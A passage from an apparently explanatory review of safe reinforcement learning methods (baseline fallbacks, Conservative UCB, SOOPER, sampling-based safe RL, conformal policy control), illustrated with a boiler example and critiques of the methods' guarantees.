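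How much the owner loses by staying within the data depends on how bad a failure is. On the boiler, always choosing Medium gains about 18%. High appears to gain far more in the log, but it is worse than Medium even on average if a burst reduces reward by more than 78 units. In that case, Medium, which the data cover well, is the best of the three recorded settings, and the larger improvement doesn't exist. For an owner who can't accept a burst at all, 18% may be enough.

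That reply is much weaker when the existing policy is failing. If most patients with a disease die under every treatment on record, most will still die under a policy choosing only among those treatments, even if it is reliably no worse than the existing one.

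## Exploring beyond the baseline with the baseline as fallback

If no log shows how to run a boiler at a higher pressure, the learner may have to try it to find out. A trial is much easier to justify if a safe baseline policy can take over before the trial does any damage. The learner acts on its own while things go well and returns control to the baseline when they start to look dangerous. The baseline is usually a program that can take over within one step, whereas a learner that asks a mentor has to wait for an answer.

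Falling back to the baseline works only for dangers that give some warning. Rising pressure may leave time to go back to Low, but if a single use of High bursts the boiler, the baseline takes over too late to prevent the damage.

### Two early methods

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that demonstrations can replace deliberate exploration. Earlier algorithms with performance guarantees sent the agent into poorly known states on purpose, to complete its model of the environment. Abbeel and Ng's learner does the following instead:

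1. Record a teacher doing the task, and fit a model to the data.
2. Run the policy that looks best in the model.
3. If it does about as well as the teacher, stop. Otherwise add the new data to the model and go back to step 2.

The model is accurate along the teacher's path, so the policy it predicts to be best should have a predicted performance at least as good as the teacher's. If that policy does worse in reality, it must have reached a situation that the model gets wrong, and the new data help correct the model there. The number of such corrections is limited, so the number of poor trials is too. But each poor trial happens on the real system. In the boiler example, a model fitted to the clean log predicts that High is the best action, and the trial that corrects this error bursts the boiler.

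*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) uses the baseline as a fallback. The learner stores situations from the baseline's behaviour, then makes small random changes to the actions and keeps those that raise the return. If the current state is too far from every stored one, the learner treats it as unknown and lets the baseline act. The method is simple, but it has the same weakness as reusing a mentor's answers. A dangerous state, such as a boiler just below its bursting pressure, may be very close to a stored one and so fail to trigger the fallback.

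### Spending a surplus

Another approach lets the learner take risks only with what it has already earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They model this as a *bandit* problem, a repeated choice among actions whose rewards don't depend on earlier choices. If μ₀ is the baseline's mean reward and α is the acceptable loss, the learner must satisfy

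(sum of the mean rewards of the actions taken so far) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, after every round t

The difference between the two sides is the learner's budget. Each use of the baseline adds αμ₀ to it, and a poor action reduces it. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, has four steps per round:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for each action's mean reward.
2. Find the action whose interval has the highest upper end.
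3. Work out the budget that would remain after taking it, if every action other than the baseline were worth only the lower end of its interval.
4. If that budget is at least zero, take the action. Otherwise use the baseline.

With α = 0.1, nine uses of the baseline pay for one trial of an action that might earn nothing.

Wu and colleagues compare Conservative UCB with a simpler plan that runs the baseline until the surplus covers everything an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose, and only then starts learning. Measured against always taking the best action, the simpler plan can multiply the lost reward by about 1/(αμ₀), ignoring constants, which is a factor of 20 when α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the loss, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term in the worst case. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to a baseline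 that may choose a different action in each round.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) suggests health care and investment as applications. Investment seems the better fit, because last year's profit can cover this year's loss. A surplus can't make up for a catastrophe in this way. The bandit model assumes that the same actions are available in the next round, but a destroyed boiler yields no reward from then on. With α = 0.1, the surplus from 9,000 uses of the baseline would cover only 1,000 rounds without reward.

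Even a burst that a crew can repair fits the theory poorly. The theory requires mean rewards between 0 and 1, so engineers who include bursts must rescale the rewards so that a burst counts as 0 and an ordinary decision as nearly 1. An acceptable loss (α) of 10% then permits a burst in about one decision in ten. To permit only one in a million, the engineers must set α to one in a million, and the learner must then use the baseline about a million times before each trial of an action it has no data on. If the engineers leave bursts out of the calculation, Conservative UCB may vent steam as early as the tenth decision, because untried actions have the highest upper confidence bounds.

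### SOOPER's switching rule

SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues, January 2026) is the most complete recent version of the fallback idea. The algorithm gives each episode the fixed cost budget from the first section, here called d. It starts with a policy from offline data or a simulator that stays within the budget, and learns a new policy that controls as much of each episode as the budget allows.

To estimate uncertainty, the algorithm first trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. The average of their predictions is the working model, and the spread, σ, measures the model's uncertainty. In the theory, a model is plausible if its predictions lie within a set multiple of σ from the average.

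SOOPER then estimates what it would cost to take one new action and let the baseline handle the rest of the episode. Finding the worst plausible model for this is too hard, so SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step:

Q_c(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ × ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ × σ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The average is over runs in the working model that begin with action a in state s and continue with the baseline. If λ is large enough, Q_c is at least as high as the cost in the worst plausible model. At step t, the new policy's action goes ahead only if

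(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ × Q_c(sₜ, aₜ) < d

Otherwise the baseline takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

Suppose a burst has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.05 and γ is 0.99. Ten steps into a run without any cost, the new policy selects an action that fires harder. The model's estimate of expected future cost is 0.01, and the uncertainty penalty adds 0.06. Discounted by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, the total is 0.063, which exceeds the budget, so the baseline takes over. More episodes reduce the model's uncertainty in this region, and the penalty drops to 0.02. The discounted total is then 0.027, which is within the budget, so the action goes ahead.

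The new policy practices risky actions inside the model. A simulated episode ends when the fallback would step in, and the learner receives a low-end estimate of the reward the baseline would have collected from there. The new policy therefore has an incentive to avoid the fallback whenever it can safely collect more reward by itself. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which leads it to gather data that will later let the rule permit more actions.

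### The safety theorem and a gap in its proof

Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost of every episode is at most d. The proof is by induction. At the start, the baseline's expected cost is at most d in every plausible model. At each later step, the rule allows a new action only if the cost so far, plus the worst plausible cost of taking that action and then handing over to the baseline, is below d. The learner can therefore always hand over at the next step without exceeding d, at least on average.

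The proof seems to have a gap, which the words "on average" obscure. Suppose SOOPER already knows the boiler perfectly, the fallback always chooses Low, and a crew repairs any burst. One use of High adds 0.01 to the expected cost, which is below the budget of 0.05, so the rule allows it. If the boiler survives, the recorded cost is still zero and the rule allows High again. This continues until the boiler bursts and the baseline takes over. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost of an episode is about 0.50, ten times the budget.

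The induction bounds the expected cost of handing over to the baseline after any single step. But the learner hands over only after bad outcomes and takes another risk after good ones. The theorem's assumptions don't appear to rule this out, since random pressure fluctuations that cross a limit 1% of the time would have the same effect. The problem disappears when outcomes are predictable, because the rule then accounts for the cost before the learner incurs it.

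A possible repair is for the algorithm to subtract each new action's predicted extra cost from the budget when the learner takes it, and never add it back, even if nothing bad happens. With a budget of 0.05, this would allow about five uses of High per episode.

Theorem 2 bounds the total difference in return between SOOPER and the best policy that meets the budget. Over N episodes, this total is at most proportional to Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment from that many episodes. If Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), as it does when the dynamics are very smooth, the average difference per episode shrinks to zero. As the uncertainty falls, the rule triggers the baseline less often.

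This result also assumes that, from every state, the baseline incurs no more cost than the best policy would. If the baseline incurs more, Wendl and colleagues expect SOOPER to converge to the best policy that can always hand over to the baseline without exceeding the cost limit. A poor fallback therefore limits how far the learner can improve. For example, if the fallback is an operator who can't control a boiler at high pressure, the learner can't safely explore high pressures.

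### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including humanoid walking, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a race car. They trained each baseline in a simulator with somewhat different physics, then continued learning on the task itself. They did five runs per task and averaged costs over 128 episodes. SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks and performed at least as well as every competing algorithm that met the limit. In another test, a baseline trained offline on 2 million recorded steps worked equally well as a starting point.

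They then trained a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the baseline's reward and kept the average cost within the limit. It also improved on a baseline learned from 25,000 steps of real driving.

The researchers also tested what the baseline contributes. When they halved the goal's radius in a navigation task, versions that used a safe fallback but learned their new policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. A version that started with the baseline's behaviour and braked in an emergency met the safety limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. A good baseline therefore helped the learner find rewards as well as stay safe. When the researchers did not end simulated episodes at the fallback, the learner kept incurring high safety costs on both tasks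 tested.

The hardware result is encouraging because it shows that a handover can be fast enough on a physical machine with delays. But the experiment measured the damage from hitting a tyre by the car's kinetic energy at the time, so a gentle bump counted for very little. It therefore tested whether average damage stayed low, which is a much weaker requirement than never crashing.

### Four assumptions on a boiler

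The proofs assume that the engineers know constants that limit how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change between states, and how complex the dynamics can be. These constants must also hold in states nobody has visited, so data from the safe region can't confirm them. As with local generalisation, a boiler that fails abruptly needs very large constants, and an engineer who had seen only its smooth behaviour would probably choose smaller ones.

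Large constants make the algorithm very cautious. The penalty weight λ in the theorem is

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β / (standard deviation of the noise)

where n is the number of measurements in the state, β is the width of the confidence range in multiples of σ, and C depends on the largest possible cost. With γ = 0.99, ten measurements, a noise level of 0.01 and the other constants equal to 1, λ is about 41,000. A total predicted uncertainty of just over one millionth would use up a budget of 0.05, so the baseline would hardly ever give up control. When Wendl and colleagues varied λ in one task, higher values made the learner meet the limit more consistently, and lower ones gave better performance.

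The second assumption is that the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics lie within the stated range. Wendl and colleagues found the spread between networks reliable in their tests, but it could fail badly on the boiler's clean log. Every network would learn from the same five harmless uses of High, so they might all predict that High is harmless. Their agreement would make σ small, and the penalty would offer no protection.

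The theorem also assumes that the cost function is known. Wendl and colleagues describe an extension in which the learner estimates the cost function, with a separate margin for uncertainty, and they used learned costs in their experiments. If the data contained no catastrophes, the learned costs would be close to zero, so engineers would again have to assign costs to warning signs such as high pressure.

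Finally, the fallback must work in the states where it takes over. SOOPER checks this in its model before every new action, which is an advantage over methods that assume it. But the check needs a policy that can run in simulation. If the baseline is a crew of human operators, the check uses a simulated copy of their behavior, which is least reliable in the unusual states where a handover is most likely.

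### Expected cost and the chance of a catastrophe

Even with all four assumptions satisfied and the proof repaired, the guarantee only limits expected cost, and discounting weakens it further for late events. With γ = 0.99, a burst after 299 steps, about five hours into a shift at one decision a minute, has a discounted cost just below 0.05. The rule could therefore allow a burst known to be certain at that point if none had occurred earlier in the run.

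The designer can correct for this by tightening the budget. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) gives a cost function that resembles the one in the first section but allows for discounting. The printed formula adds a term that it should subtract, so no policy could satisfy it. With the sign corrected, it amounts to giving each unsafe step a cost of 1 and setting the budget to γ^T × δ, where T is the number of steps and δ is the acceptable probability of ever leaving the safe region. The factor γ^T makes up for the low weight that discounting gives to late steps. For δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the budget is 0.018 for 100 steps but only about 0.000002 for 1,000.

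The limit also applies to each episode separately, and learning takes many episodes. If each of 200 episodes carries a 5% risk of a burst, at least one burst is practically certain. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require a limit of about 0.005% per episode and a baseline that demonstrably meets it. Wendl and colleagues name two open problems that matter here. One is limiting the probability of reaching particular states. The other is learning in a single continuous run without resets, which is relevant because a burst boiler can't be reset for the next episode.

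### Better policies on the other side of a danger

A learner that must stay safe at every stage may never reach the best policy, however long it explores. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this limit explicit. Its algorithm randomly samples several complete models of the environment, rather than penalising uncertainty, and considers only policies that stay within a slightly reduced cost limit in every model. If at least one model is close to the real environment, such a policy is safe there too. The algorithm also requires each episode to visit enough uncertain states, and stops learning when no safe policy can do so.

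They prove in their second theorem that the final policy is nearly as good as any policy the learner could change gradually into one of the policies known to be safe at the start, with every policy along the way safe by a small margin. The margin is necessary because finite data never removes all uncertainty.

The reason for this condition is that the learner collects data only by running policies it already considers safe. Those data make its cost estimates accurate for these policies and for slightly different ones, so it can add the slightly different policies that are safe and repeat. If every gradual route to a better policy passes through unsafe ones, the learner stops before reaching it.

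Suppose a boiler's fuel valve can stay at any position from 0 to 1, and the operators know that positions up to 0.3 are safe. Positions up to 0.4 are in fact safe, those between 0.4 and 0.6 cause destructive vibration, and those above 0.6 are safe again and much more efficient. The learner can work its way up to about 0.4, but it has no safe way to find out that 0.7 is fine. An engineer with a model of the vibration could add 0.7 to the starting set of safe positions.

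A randomized policy could also get across by choosing 0.7 in one episode out of 100. Even if 0.7 is certain to burst the boiler, this adds at most 0.01 to the expected number of bursts per episode. A budget based on expected cost may permit that, but the owner may still be wrong to allow it, because the trial itself could be fatal.

In simulation, Vignola and colleagues' algorithm met the cost limit throughout learning on two standard control tasks, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both. They also trained a real race car safely in three repetitions, using neural networks instead of the models the theorem covers. For a 45-number state like the car's, a 5% error probability and a complexity constant of 1, the theorem requires at least 18 billion sampled models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be large, but report that far fewer models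 suffice in practice.

### Calibrating how far to depart

All these methods need a model of the environment. *Conformal* methods instead use past cases to calibrate a decision rule, and assume little more than that the next case comes from the same source. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) applies this to deciding whether to treat a patient. It calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the patient would do well without the treatment and badly with it. If the p-value is at most a chosen α, the evidence against harm is strong enough to treat. Otherwise, the rule keeps the default of no treatment.

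Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use past cases to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They cap the density ratio between the two at a number β. A small β gives almost the safe policy, and a large one gives almost the new policy. Earlier methods left the user to choose such a number by trial and error. Here the user states an acceptable rate of violations, and the algorithm finds β:

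1. Collect cases from the safe policy, and record which ones violated the constraint.
2. For a given β, use importance sampling to estimate how often the capped policy would violate it.
3. Add a margin for the next case, which nobody has seen yet.
4. Start with the most cautious policy, raise β, and stop before the estimate exceeds the acceptable rate.
5. Run the capped policy by drawing actions and rejecting some of them at random.

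Searching outwards from the safe policy in step 4 reduces the risk of choosing a policy that passes by luck, a risk that also arises in Thomas and colleagues' test. Prinster and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for finite amounts of data if the choice of β doesn't depend too heavily on any single case. The user can change the acceptable rate without retraining the new policy.

Conformal methods usually set the margin by counting the unseen case as a violation. In a simplified calculation for the boiler, that case can have a weight of up to β, so with 10,000 clean decisions the estimated violation rate is about β/10,000. If the owner accepts one burst in 1,000 decisions, β can be about 10, and the learner may use High at most ten times as often as the operators do. If the owner accepts only one in a million, even the baseline fails the test. The method therefore accounts for how weak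 the evidence from a clean record is, unlike most of the learners trained on this log.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on answering medical questions, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because the learner wasted fewer tests on molecules that nobody could make. A violation in that task results in one failed test, so the learner can tolerate a violation rate of several per cent and soon has plenty of violations to learn from.

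Calibration also goes out of date as the policy changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) examines controllers that use a conformal bound on their model's prediction error to keep a machine within safe limits. Adding the bound changes how the controller acts, so the machine no longer follows the paths used to calculate the bound. Prinster and colleagues can correct for this by reweighting, since they know exactly how the probabilities of the actions have changed. Reweighting doesn't account for changes in the boiler itself, such as scale building up in the tubes, so the owner would need fresh cases from the baseline before relying on the same β again.
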